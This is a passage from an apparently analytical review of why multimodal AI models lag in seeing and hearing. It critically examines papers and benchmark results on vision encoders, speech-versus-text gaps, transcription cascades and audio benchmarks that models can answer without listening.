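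*Blinded by Language* finds that the backbone can help as well as hurt. Multimodal models score 10–15% lower than their own encoders on perception tasks such as recognising objects, but considerably higher on counting and on relations between objects. The paper attributes the lower scores partly to how answers are marked. A classifier built on an encoder chooses from fixed labels, while a language model writes its answer freely and can lose marks for format or for not following instructions. Some of the gap may therefore have little to do with sight.

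### Facts that arrive in different forms

A model may recognise all the facts it receives and still fail to combine them. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small logic problems. For example, the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple" together imply that Bob is purple. The rules were always in text, but a fact could be a written sentence, a spoken recording or a simple diagram linking a name to a quality.

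In the hardest version, the model needed three facts at once. These are the percentages of correct answers when all three came in the same form and when each came in a different one:

| Model | All in text | All in sound | All in pictures | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 87.7 | 59.4 | 50.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8 | 98.8 | 87.5 | 49.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 74.8 | 48.8 |
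| Phi-4 Multimodal | 99.6 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| Average | 94.6 | 82.4 | 73.2 | 52.0 |

Mixing the three forms of input gave an average score 21 points below the picture score. The weakness of pictures alone doesn't explain this, because mixing should then give a score somewhere between the picture score and the text score. Repeating the same fact in all three forms also lowered accuracy, by 5.7 points compared with text alone. On the CrossMath number puzzles, Qwen3.5-Plus likewise did worse when an image of the puzzle was added to its text table.

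In a related test, only one form of input held the fact that mattered, and the others held distractions. The models answered much better when asked to list all the facts before reasoning from them. Qwen3-VL-8B similarly solved printed arithmetic from its own transcripts. Wang and colleagues also spread attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, more evenly in the first four backbone layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. This improved the answers, while the same change in later layers did little. The problem therefore seems to begin in the early layers, where the different inputs first mix.

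Wang and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is combining information rather than perceiving it. Their diagrams are too simple to support that claim about sight in general, because the models were unlikely to have trouble perceiving them. The weakness is also not common to every model of this kind. Phi-4 lost less than a point relative to its picture score, and the other three models account for most of the average drop. All four models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

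### What captions leave out and what text teaches

Most multimodal models learn about pictures largely through words. Many use encoders such as CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to their captions. If two photographs showed headphones with differently tangled cables, but both had the caption "tangled headphones on a desk", this training wouldn't reward CLIP for telling them apart. Gao and colleagues predict that encoders trained this way keep an object's category and the rough layout of a scene but lose exact shapes, connections and strokes.

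The direct readouts by Fu and colleagues give this idea some support. On matching points in two photographs, the readout scored 81.9% with DINOv2, which learned without captions, but only 63.2% with SigLIP and 53.2% with CLIP, which both learned from captions. CLIP did better than DINOv2 on art style, 76.1% to 67.5%. But a fourth encoder, trained only to sort photographs into named categories, scored 71.9% on the matching task. A category name gives even less information about a picture than a caption does, so thin captions can't be the whole reason for CLIP's poor score.

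A language model also learns something about sight from text, before it is trained on any pictures. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on different kinds of text, then attached an encoder and gave them all the same training on pictures. In one set of experiments, they trained 16 models, each on a single kind of text, such as code, law or writing about food.

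Training on code, mathematics and academic writing produced some of the best scores on a group of tests that includes counting and judging space. So did training on writing about art and food, which is rich in visual description. A little visual description was enough, but adding more text that involves reasoning kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the training text. The best mixture in a later search had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

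By contrast, no specialised kind of text consistently improved perception, and general web pages worked best. Perception also depended more than reasoning did on the encoder and on the examples used in picture training. When Han and colleagues removed the perception examples, scores fell most on reading text and charts and on general questions about pictures. Removing the reasoning examples did much less harm. Text can apparently teach a model to reason about what is in a picture, but it is a poor substitute for training on pictures.

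These effects are small, and some may not involve sight at all. Across the mixtures in the search, average scores on the visual tests ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%. The tests include AI2D and MMMU, which other models can partly answer without the images. So a model trained on more mathematics and science text may just be guessing better. Han and colleagues themselves show that models can exploit language this way.

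Visual knowledge also includes the names of things, and rare things are harder for models to name. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,500 questions that ask for the exact name of something in a picture, such as a species, a building or a product. "Dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro got 47.4% right, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. Human reviewers checked that the hardest questions were hard because the subject was rare, not because the picture was unclear.

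Zhou and colleagues say models score higher on brands and sports because the web has so many pictures of them, and they call nature and culture weak spots. But Gemini scored lowest on places and buildings, and ByteDance's Seed 1.5 scored higher on nature than on anything except sports.

The totals are low partly because the researchers removed every question that five leading models all got right and kept only some of the other easy ones. The scores also don't separate visual knowledge from general knowledge. A model that can't name a rare orchid may never have read about it either, and a fair test would ask about the same orchid in words. Scores have risen a little since. On a version that requires an answer to every question, Moonshot AI, which created the test, lists its own model, Kimi K3, at 51.0% and the best competitor at 56.7%.

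### When pictures improve reading

Training a model on pictures can make it better at one kind of text task, which wouldn't be expected if text and pictures simply competed for space in the model. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave models long lists of plain-text statements, such as "Orange is liked by John" and "John lives in Mumbai", then asked where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3-VL-8B got 76.0% right, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B, the text-only model it was built from.

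To find out why, the researchers trained a small model on a similar puzzle about coloured shapes. For example, the text might mention a red circle and a green triangle, then say that the circle goes with item A and the triangle with item B. The model should then match "red" to item A. It learned to do this perfectly with up to eight shapes, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. After training on pictures of the shapes, and then on a mixture of pictures and text, it averaged 69.5% on the longer text lists, although it had still never trained on more than eight shapes at once.

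The text-only model had learned to track the answer by its position in the list, for example as the second item, a shortcut that fails on longer lists. Pictures have no such fixed order, so the model had to link each colour to its shape by content, and it kept doing so when it went back to text. Part of the gain came from practice with longer inputs, because a picture takes up many tokens. Padding the text with meaningless tokens instead of using pictures raised accuracy to 57.5%, and using both raised it to 83.6%.

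The small model is better evidence than the comparison between the two Qwen models, because Qwen3-VL also received much additional training that included text. The benefit was much smaller in the oldest generation that Buzeta and colleagues tested, where the average on the two-step questions rose only from 30.6% to 30.8%. Still, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also describes joint training on text and pictures as improving both. The imbalance in training may explain why models know less about pictures, but models can learn to see without getting worse at reading.

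### Reasoning in words

A multimodal model usually encodes a picture once and then reasons by writing text, whereas a person tracing one line through a tangle can keep looking at it. A phrase the model writes, such as "the line curves down the left side", may fit many lines. If the next step relies on that phrase instead of the picture, the model can easily follow the wrong line.

Gao and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation. Let *x* be the picture, *f*(*x*) the encoder's output, *z\** an ideal representation that keeps everything the task needs, and $\tilde{z}$ what could still be recovered after the projector. Then

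$$\lVert z^{*} - \tilde{z} \rVert \le \lVert z^{*} - f(x) \rVert + \lVert f(x) - \tilde{z} \rVert.$$

The first term on the right is what the encoder gets wrong, and the second is what the projector loses. They argue that the second term can't be zero for questions about exact shapes, because the projector places pictures with the same meaning but different geometry close together. The model would then be unable to tell such pictures apart, however much it reasoned afterwards.

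The inequality only sets an upper limit on the total loss. The claim that some loss is unavoidable rests on the assumption about the projector, and the researchers' own experiment counts against a strong version of that assumption. When they trained only the encoder, leaving the projector and backbone unchanged, the model went from reading none of the hidden text to reading 87% of it. The original projector could evidently carry the information once the encoder supplied it in a suitable form.

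Hidden text is also a poor test of whether words can represent shapes, because the answer is itself text. A trained encoder can recognise the text and give the backbone something easy to name. Worked examples hardly helped. With three in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one correct answer to three on the 40 fused Chinese characters, and stayed at zero on the other tasks. This suggests that the model wasn't perceiving the characters, but is weak evidence about the medium in which it reasons.

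The image tokens stay in the sequence, and the backbone can use them again for every word it writes, so it is also too simple to say that models look only once. Gao and colleagues accept that this is a partial way of looking back, but they object that the tokens never change, so the model can't use the encoder to examine the third crossing more closely.

Line-following puzzles, the only kind in BabyVision that training didn't improve, fit the explanation better. But if words were the only obstacle, models that can draw should do much better. The image generators tested on BabyVision's mazes failed too, and three models in the Turing Eye Test that can produce both images and text scored zero on every task.

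### Finding the faulty part

A direct readout, when it succeeds, is the clearest way to tell a fault in the encoder from one later in the model. A failed readout is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that the readout can't use. Gao and colleagues' main evidence comes from training instead, so their original encoder may still have recorded some information about the hidden text in a form that the backbone couldn't learn to use.

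Results differ when only one part of the model is trained at a time. For hidden text, only training the encoder helped, but Fu and colleagues found that training the backbone helped most on the majority of their tasks. They used 5,000 examples per task and adjusted the same number of parameters in each part, so the backbone's advantage wasn't merely due to its size. Differences between the tasks could explain both results. The encoder already supplied the information needed to match points in photographs, and the backbone had to learn to use it. With hidden text, the encoder apparently gave the backbone nothing usable.

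However, training one part of a model can improve its score even if that part wasn't at fault. Sun and colleagues, for example, got a large gain on printed arithmetic by training only the encoder of a model that could already read the problems. It is better evidence of where the fault lies when training a part doesn't help. If the encoder's output had contained the hidden text in an accessible form, training the backbone should have raised the score well above zero.

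*Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) paired the same type of encoder with Qwen3 backbones of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Shrinking the backbone caused the largest losses on visual tasks, although knowledge and reasoning might be expected to suffer first. From the largest backbone to the smallest, performance fell by 48% on locating objects in a picture and by 38% on judging how similar pictures look, but much less on a test of science knowledge.

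They then split the work between two models. One described what was relevant to the question in the picture, and the other answered from that description without the picture. Shrinking the first model from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 points on tasks like those in its training and by 7 on an unfamiliar test. Shrinking the second had a similar effect. Perception therefore seems to depend on the backbone's size about as much as reasoning does.

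This design has two weaknesses. The first model has to put what it sees into words, so poor writing counts as poor perception. And although Endo and Yeung-Levy describe the visual representations as fixed, their training adjusted every part of the model, so the encoders may no longer be identical. One exception to the pattern was sorting photographs into ordinary categories, which small models did very well and which made up much of the training. Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that a small backbone can't learn all the skills that visual questions call for, and training the small models on the single skill of writing captions did help.

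A larger backbone doesn't always help, though. Qwen2.5-VL scored close to zero on the Turing Eye Test with both 7 and 72 billion parameters, so something other than size is probably limiting its performance there.

### Which explanation fits which failure

| Failure | Best-supported cause | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text hidden in dots or scenery | Encoder | No direct readout of the untrained encoder |
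| Matching points or judging depth in photographs | Backbone doesn't use the encoder's output | Old models, and a readout that knows where to look |
| Counting the legs of a five-legged dog | Language prior overrides the encoder's output | The probe had practised the task |
| Using facts split between text, sound and pictures | Combining the inputs | Small models, one of which hardly suffered |
| Naming rare plants or buildings | Too few examples in training | No matching test in words |
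| Solving printed arithmetic | Skipped reasoning | Much smaller losses in other models and tests |
| Following a tangled line | Unsettled | No test that separates seeing the line from describing it |

Most of these experiments require access to a model's internals, so researchers ran them on open models, nearly all of which are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Outsiders can't inspect the encoder of GPT-6 Astra or train its backbone separately. So although Guo and colleagues labeled more than half of the errors on Humanity's Sixth Sense as failures of perception, they couldn't tell whether the encoder failed to encode the facts or the backbone failed to use them.

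Researchers could make progress on the tangled-lines problem with just an open model. They could mark two points on a picture and train a probe on the encoder's output to predict whether the same line joins them. If the probe failed even after plenty of training, the encoder would be the most likely cause. If the probe succeeded where the full model failed, the fault would lie later in the model, and the next test would be whether the model could follow the line one crossing at a time. If it could, that would suggest that it loses track of the path over many steps, as the explanation about reasoning in words predicts.

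## How far does hearing lag, and why?

Some models now answer spoken questions about as well as typed ones, while others score more than 30 points lower when the question is spoken. Hearing involves at least three abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. It has to recognize the words, reason about them, and pick up what a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice, music, rhythm, background events and the direction of a sound.

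When listening, models are best at recognising words. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 4.4% for a large version of the speech recogniser Whisper on recordings of books read aloud, and 13.7% on a more varied collection.

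### Conversations by voice

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models keep up with a longer conversation. It uses 452 unscripted English conversations recorded with 47 speakers. The model receives the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier replies as text, and produces only the final reply. To pass, that reply must meet every criterion written for the conversation. Some conversations require the model to remember a detail, such as a nut allergy when the user later asks for a dessert. Others require it to keep following an instruction, stay consistent with earlier replies, or follow a speaker who changes their mind mid-sentence.

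The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed 54.7% of the conversations, and GPT-4o Audio Preview passed 25.4%. The number of turns made little difference, but the amount of speech did for one kind of task, staying consistent. The models averaged 33.3% on it when the user had spoken for up to a minute and 20.0% after three to five minutes.

By October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* showed a top score of 81.95% on MultiChallenge, the text test that inspired this one. The top scores on the spoken test were 60.40% for replies in text and 48.45% for replies in speech. The three scores belong to different models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and gpt-realtime-2), so the first drop can't be attributed to listening alone, or the second to speaking alone.

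The text test also uses different conversations. For the spoken test, Gosai and colleagues added the changes of mind and the background sounds, and their contributors steered each conversation until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. Gemini 4 Argon's leaderboard scores are 78.70% on the text test and 58.41% on the spoken one, but that 20-point difference combines the effects of speech and of different questions.

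The two scores on the spoken test come from the same conversations. But when Gosai and colleagues ran four models both ways, the average score fell only from 19.4% with written replies to 16.8% with spoken ones. Most of the 12-point gap between the two leaders may therefore reflect a difference between the models.

### The same conversations, typed and spoken

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), by researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba, compares models' performance on speech and text versions of 354 conversations from the same test. It leaves out the memory tasks that depend on background sounds and adds speech and text versions in nine other languages. The transcripts keep the hesitations and corrections. The English speech comes from the original recordings, and a speech synthesiser produced the rest.

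The researchers also had each model transcribe the user's turns, then replaced some or all of the audio with those transcripts. The table shows the percentage of conversations passed, averaged over the ten languages.

| Model | Original transcript | Speech | Own transcript of earlier turns | Own transcript of latest turn | Own transcript of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 38.6 | 58.6 |
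| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 38.1 |

Meta's Muse Spark came first on transcripts and last on speech. Qwen3.8 Omni lost less than a point going from transcripts to speech, and came first on speech in all ten languages. Alibaba makes Qwen, so the researchers had an interest in that result, although an OpenAI model graded the answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which leads Scale's spoken test, lost about seven points on this one. If that is typical, most of the 20-odd points between the text and spoken leaderboards come from differences in their questions and models rather than from speech.

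The loss also depends on the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.8 points in English and 14.7 in Chinese. Synthetic speech probably doesn't explain the difference, since using it for the English conversations changed this model's score by only 0.6 points.

The split used earlier for printed text shows where Muse Spark's loss comes from:

$$64.0 - 32.4 = (64.0 - 58.6) + (58.6 - 32.4) = 5.4 + 26.2.$$

The model's score fell by 5.4 points when it answered from its own transcripts instead of the original ones, and by a further 26.2 points when it answered directly from the sound. It could evidently transcribe most of what it heard and answer from the transcript, so failing to recognize the words explains only a small part of the loss.

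Replacing the earlier turns helped more than replacing the latest one. The gains were 20.1 and 6.2 points for Muse Spark, and 5.7 and 2.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that earlier speech is an important source of the loss, but acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the position of the speech from the amount replaced. The conversations average just over five user turns, or about four earlier turns for each latest one, so the gain per replaced turn was larger for the latest turn in both models. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, in which every spoken turn lowers performance somewhat.

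Similar average scores from speech and transcripts can hide different successes and failures. When given speech, Qwen3.8 Omni failed 11.6% of the memory criteria that it had met from the transcript, but it offset these failures by meeting other criteria only from speech. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs.

### Few words, many tokens

Speech spreads each word over many tokens, which may be one reason a model fails to use words it can transcribe. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, uses about seven and a half times as many tokens for speech as for its transcript. A word that is one token in text becomes several in speech, none of which holds the whole word.

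In work on geometric alignment, Hsu and colleagues measured how Qwen2.5-Omni distributes its attention just before it answers. In the last layers, 90% of the attention was typically spread over 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. Compressing the recording or merging its tokens corrected some of the errors the model made only with speech.

Scattered attention may not cause the errors. On spoken questions, the model's attention was about as scattered when it was right as when it was wrong. When the researchers altered the attention directly, they changed how strongly the model preferred one answer over another, regardless of which was correct.

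Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a model designed to narrow the difference in length between speech and text. It turns each second of sound into 200 tokens, then combines them so that the backbone receives only 6.25 units per second. It was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio. On exam questions read aloud, the model scored 3.4 points lower when it listened and spoke than when it read and wrote. For three other open models, the drop was 22 to 59 points.

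Much of that advantage is in speaking, though. When the models listened but wrote their answers, Kimi-Audio lost 2.8 points and MiMo-Audio 3.0. Kimi-Audio's 59-point drop therefore came almost entirely from having to speak.

### Similar inside, different in the end

Representations of speech and text are already similar in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, and Hsu and colleagues found the same in MiniCPM-o. In both models, the answers diverge in later layers, so making the representations more alike may not be a good way to close the gap.

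To follow an answer as it forms, they calculated what the model would prefer if it had to answer at each layer. Let $q_\ell(c)$ be the probability of answer *c* at layer $\ell$, and let *y* be the correct answer. The margin is then

$$m_\ell = q_\ell(y) - \max_{c \neq y} q_\ell(c),$$

which is positive when the correct answer is ahead. On the reasoning puzzles that Qwen2.5-Omni solved only from text, the margin in the last six of its 28 layers averaged 0.135 higher for text than for speech. On those that it solved only from speech, the margin was 0.230 higher for speech.

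Some such difference was bound to appear, because the researchers grouped the puzzles by which version the model got right. It is more informative that the difference emerged after the middle layers, where the representations of speech and text had already become similar. A remedy that only makes those representations more alike may therefore miss the stage where the errors arise. Qwen2-Audio failed differently, because its representations of speech and text never aligned well.

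### Losing track of who said what

The gap in reasoning can come almost entirely from one kind of puzzle. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, gave two small models 1,000 puzzles of four kinds as text and as synthetic speech. These are the percentages they solved:

| Puzzle | Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | Qwen2.5-Omni, text | Phi-4 Multimodal, speech | Phi-4 Multimodal, text |
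|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of adjectives | 73.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 | 61.6 |
| Following directions | 58.0 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| Plausible sentences about sport | 55.6 | 56.4 | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| Who is telling the truth | 52.8 | 86.8 | 50.8 | 91.6 |

Without the truth-telling puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni would have scored 1.9 points higher on speech than on text, and Phi-4's gap would have shrunk from 13.1 points to 3.9.

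In one of these puzzles, Alexis tells the truth, Shenna says that Alexis does, and three more people each vouch for the person before them. The question is whether the last one, Inga, tells the truth. She does, but Qwen2.5-Omni answered no when it heard the puzzle. The researchers then told it to list the people, write down who claimed what, and work through the claims in order. It misheard Ka as "Cass" and Inga as "Ignatia", but it correctly followed who vouched for whom and got the right answer.

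This instruction raised accuracy from speech by 16.4 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 24.4 for Phi-4. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the encoder blurs the boundaries between words, so the model loses the link between a person and a claim unless it writes the link down. With the same instruction, accuracy from speech was still below accuracy from text by 26.4 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 12.0 for Phi-4, so they overstate the recovery when they describe the speech scores as returning to nearly the level of text.

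Misheard names don't seem to be the main problem. Replacing every name in the written puzzles with a random string lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by only 3.6 points. But each string must have stood for the same person throughout, or the puzzles would have been unsolvable, so this control doesn't cover cases where a model hears the same name in two different ways.

Skipped reasoning is a serious rival explanation, at least for Phi-4. The model wrote out its full reasoning when it read the puzzles, but 97% of its replies to speech were under 30 characters. Small models also skipped the reasoning on printed arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a general request to think step by step added only 2.4 points, which suggests that listing the people matters. But when the researchers tested the parts of their instruction separately, listing the people produced only seven more correct answers out of 250 than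 reasoning step by step.

### Training the gap away

*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) uses a training method called TARS. The model attempts each question several times from text and several times from speech, and earns a reward for correct answers. An attempt from speech also earns more if its internal representations and final written response resemble those of a successful attempt from text. The scores below are averages over two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

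| Model | Speech, before | Speech, after | Text, before | Text, after | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 63.2 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.3 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 75.6 |

The gap fell from 15.2 points to 4.0 for Phi-4 and from 4.9 to 1.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The paper reports that Phi-4 recovered 100.45% of its text ability, but this figure compares the trained model's speech score with the original language model's text score. Text scores had also risen, so a gap remained.

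Phi-4's word error rate stayed at about 4.2%, and the training left the encoder and projector unchanged, so the model had not become better at recognising words. In a separate comparison, Phi-4 scored 63.2% from speech before training, 70.1% when only told to reason step by step, 76.9% after similar training on text alone, and 79.6% after the full method. Training on text alone thus produced 13.7 of the 16.4 points gained. The trained models also beat the cascades, but the language models in those cascades had received no such training.

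Cui and colleagues instead changed what the backbone receives. In their model, TextPro-SLM, the encoder produces a transcript, which enters the backbone as ordinary text tokens. One extra token in front summarises how the speaker sounded. This is close to a cascade, except that the backbone also receives some information about the voice.

The gap here is the original language model's score on text minus the speech model's score on speech. Over six tests, it averaged 0.7 points for the larger version of TextPro-SLM, 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.3 for a cascade built on Whisper. On spoken mathematics, which needs more reasoning, it grew to 5.0 for TextPro-SLM and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Even for TextPro-SLM, the gap rose from 0.7 points on elementary mathematics to 10.9 on college mathematics.

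TextPro-SLM did surprisingly well with a single voice token, averaging 64.8% on recognising emotion, gender, age and accent, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Inserting a voice token for every five text tokens raised the average only to 65.8%. But these four traits are mostly properties of a whole utterance, and one averaged token can't capture which word the speaker stressed. The tests also included no music or background sounds.

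### What cascades keep and what they throw away

Cascades, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model, can still beat models that process audio directly. Gosai and colleagues gave several text models Whisper transcripts of the conversations in their test. They reported results on 67 tasks separately because these tasks involve interruptions, side conversations or cues in the sound.

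| Model | Other 385 tasks, direct | Other 385 tasks, cascade | The 67 tasks, direct | The 67 tasks, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 41.6 | 45.7 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | | 51.2 | | 35.8 |
| GPT Realtime | 24.2 | | 19.4 | |

A cascade that passed transcripts to GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as OpenAI's own voice model on the ordinary tasks. It also scored well ahead on the tasks chosen for their sound, because the words and the situation often reveal a speaker's mood. A model that reasons better can therefore beat a weaker one that hears the audio, even if it gets only the text. When the same model was tested both ways, though, it usually scored lower with a transcript than with audio. Gemini 3 Pro lost 5.7 points on the ordinary tasks and 14.9 on the 67 chosen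 for their sound, though the second drop is a difference of only ten tasks.

Which approach scores higher can also depend on the type of question. Hsu and colleagues found that a cascade raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score on reasoning puzzles from 59.9% to 67.4%, but lowered it on spoken exam questions from 70.2% to 59.2%. Whisper got fewer than 5% of the words wrong on both. The exam questions came with spoken answer options, where one transcription error can matter more than several in a story. Cui and colleagues also noticed that Whisper becomes less stable when a recording contains both a question and its options.

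Even models that receive the sound often miss what a transcript leaves out. In 42 of the memory tasks that Gosai and colleagues used, the important detail is a noise or a tone of voice from an earlier turn. For example, heavy rain behind the user's first words should affect later advice about what to wear. Models scored 36.5% lower, in relative terms, on these tasks than on those where the user had stated the detail. They failed even when the recordings were short, so they had often missed the cue rather than forgotten it.

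### Pitch, echo and direction

People remain far better than most models at judging simple properties of sound. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short clips with two-choice questions, such as whether a sound is high or low, or which of two is louder. The differences are large enough for people to hear easily. Three people averaged 91% on a tenth of the 2,400 questions. The best of 36 systems, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%, and about half scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows selected results.

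| Property | People | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Pitch | 93 | 87 | 77 |
| Counting | 100 | 82 | 71 |
| Duration | 92 | 77 | 68 |
| Loudness | 87 | 75 | 63 |
| Timbre | 97 | 73 | 75 |
| Echo | 100 | 68 | 55 |
| Tempo | 87 | 65 | 59 |
| Distance | 80 | 51 | 51 |
| Direction | 83 | 51 | 49 |

Gemini's score on direction has a simple explanation, since Google's software merges the stereo channels before the model receives them.

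People found it easier to compare two sounds than to judge one alone. On loudness, they got 97% of comparisons right but 77% of single judgments. Models did not show this pattern. Qwen3-Omni scored 99% when counting in one clip and 65% when comparing two.

Step-by-step reasoning helped little because the model reasoned from what it had misheard. When asked whether a clip lasted longer than 2.4 seconds, the reasoning version of MiMo-Audio wrote that it had timed the sound at about 2.5 seconds. It concluded that the clip was longer, which followed from its estimate but was wrong.

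To find out where the information is lost, Sun and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of eight models. The probes averaged at least 60%, while most of the full models scored near 50%, and the researchers conclude that the encoders capture cues the rest of the model doesn't use. Each probe had only 50 training questions and 50 test questions, so a single score could easily be off by 14 points, though the averages are much more reliable. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest system, did better than the probe on its own encoder, so there is no sign that it leaves information unused.

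*RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, compared 26 models with 24 people on 32 kinds of task involving speech, other sounds and music. Six models ranked above the people overall, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first. But every model did worse than people on auditory processing tasks, which include telling overlapping speech sounds apart, following a rhythm and locating a sound. The models averaged 43.8% on these tasks and 56.2% on knowledge tasks, such as working out what a machine does from its noise.

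In the overall ranking, a model can therefore make up for weak hearing with knowledge it could have learned from text. The ranking also includes an efficiency score based on the number of reasoning tokens, which people don't produce.

People don't win every comparison. On one part of *ESCUCHA* (2026), a test of Spanish speech, Qwen3-Omni scored 88% and people scored 79%.

### Answering without listening

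Models can often answer sound benchmarks without the recording, just as they can often answer image benchmarks without the picture. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight open models on three widely used tests of speech, sound and music, with and without the audio. One question, for example, asks for the source of a "moo" sound, so its wording gives away the answer. The last column corrects for guessing with the method used earlier for pictures.

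| Test | With audio | Without | Guessing | Share kept | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 72% | 42% |

The audio raised scores most on speech questions and least on MMAU-Pro's questions about general sounds, where it added 2.9 points. It added 18.8 points on MMAU's music questions.

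A high benchmark score can make a model seem to hear better than it does. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% on MMAU with the audio, but it also scored 60.9% without it. On SonicBench's two-choice questions about basic properties of sound, it scored 49%, about what guessing would give.

Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five equal pieces. They report that only 3.0–4.2% of the questions that needed audio also needed the whole clip. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted a question as answerable from a fragment if the model got it right with any one of the fragments. With four options and five fragments, random guessing would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time. The average scores are more reliable. On MMAU's music questions, the average was 64.6% with half a clip and 65.9% with the whole clip, so those questions seldom test whether a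 model can follow a piece of music from beginning to end.

Other tests are harder to answer without the audio. On *MedMosaic* (2026), which uses medical recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% with the audio and 38.1% without it. On ESCUCHA, a small text-only model scored 41% from the questions alone, compared with 23% for random guessing.

### From small models to the leading ones

Nearly all the experiments on causes and remedies used open models with about seven billion parameters, and most used synthetic speech. Human speech can be harder for models than synthetic speech. When Gosai and colleagues replaced their recordings with synthetic versions, models that replied in text gained about two points on average, and GPT Realtime gained five.

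One finding does seem to hold for larger systems. Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered most of their losses when they worked from their own transcripts, so they too could transcribe words that they failed to use. Qwen3.8 Omni shows that the gap isn't inevitable, at least for conversations whose meaning is entirely in the words.

The explanation that models lose track of who said what fits the larger systems less well. If they had this trouble, they should struggle when a speaker changes an order from five sticks of butter to ten and back to five. But when the ten-language test switched from text to speech, five of the six models kept a larger share of their successes on such corrections than on any other kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94.5% of its successes on corrections, compared with 79.8% on memory. Muse Spark kept only 68.0% on corrections, but even fewer on remembering instructions,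 at 56.9%.

There is less evidence about how well the leading systems hear sounds other than words. The newest Google model in SonicBench is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. RAIL includes the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still trailed people on auditory processing. But RAIL appeared in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

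## How far can a model work around weak sight and hearing?

A model can work around weak sight or hearing almost completely if it can turn the picture or recording into text or numbers that keep everything the task needs. Muse Spark, for example, recovered most of the performance it lost on spoken conversations by working from its own transcripts. Workarounds help much less when nobody can say in advance which details will matter, as with most photographs.

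### Enlarging, measuring, drawing and transcribing

The simplest workaround is to cut out part of a picture and look at it again. Recent Claude models shrink a 3840-by-2160 scan to about 4,784 image tokens, so a 1280-by-720 section, a ninth of the scan, gets only about 530. If that section is sent as a separate picture, it keeps all its pixels and gets 1,196 tokens. Doubling its width and height first would raise that to 4,784, although this adds no information. Cropping helps with small print, but not with letters like those in the Turing Eye Test, which are so large that shrinking the picture makes them easier to read.

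A model that can run code can also measure a picture instead of judging it by eye. Suppose a drawing labels one edge as 2 inches long, and a program finds that the edge spans 400 pixels. A gap of 30 pixels is then 30 × 2/400 = 0.15 inches wide. This works on a flat drawing with a constant scale but not on a photograph, which is why tools did little to reduce one common depth error on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

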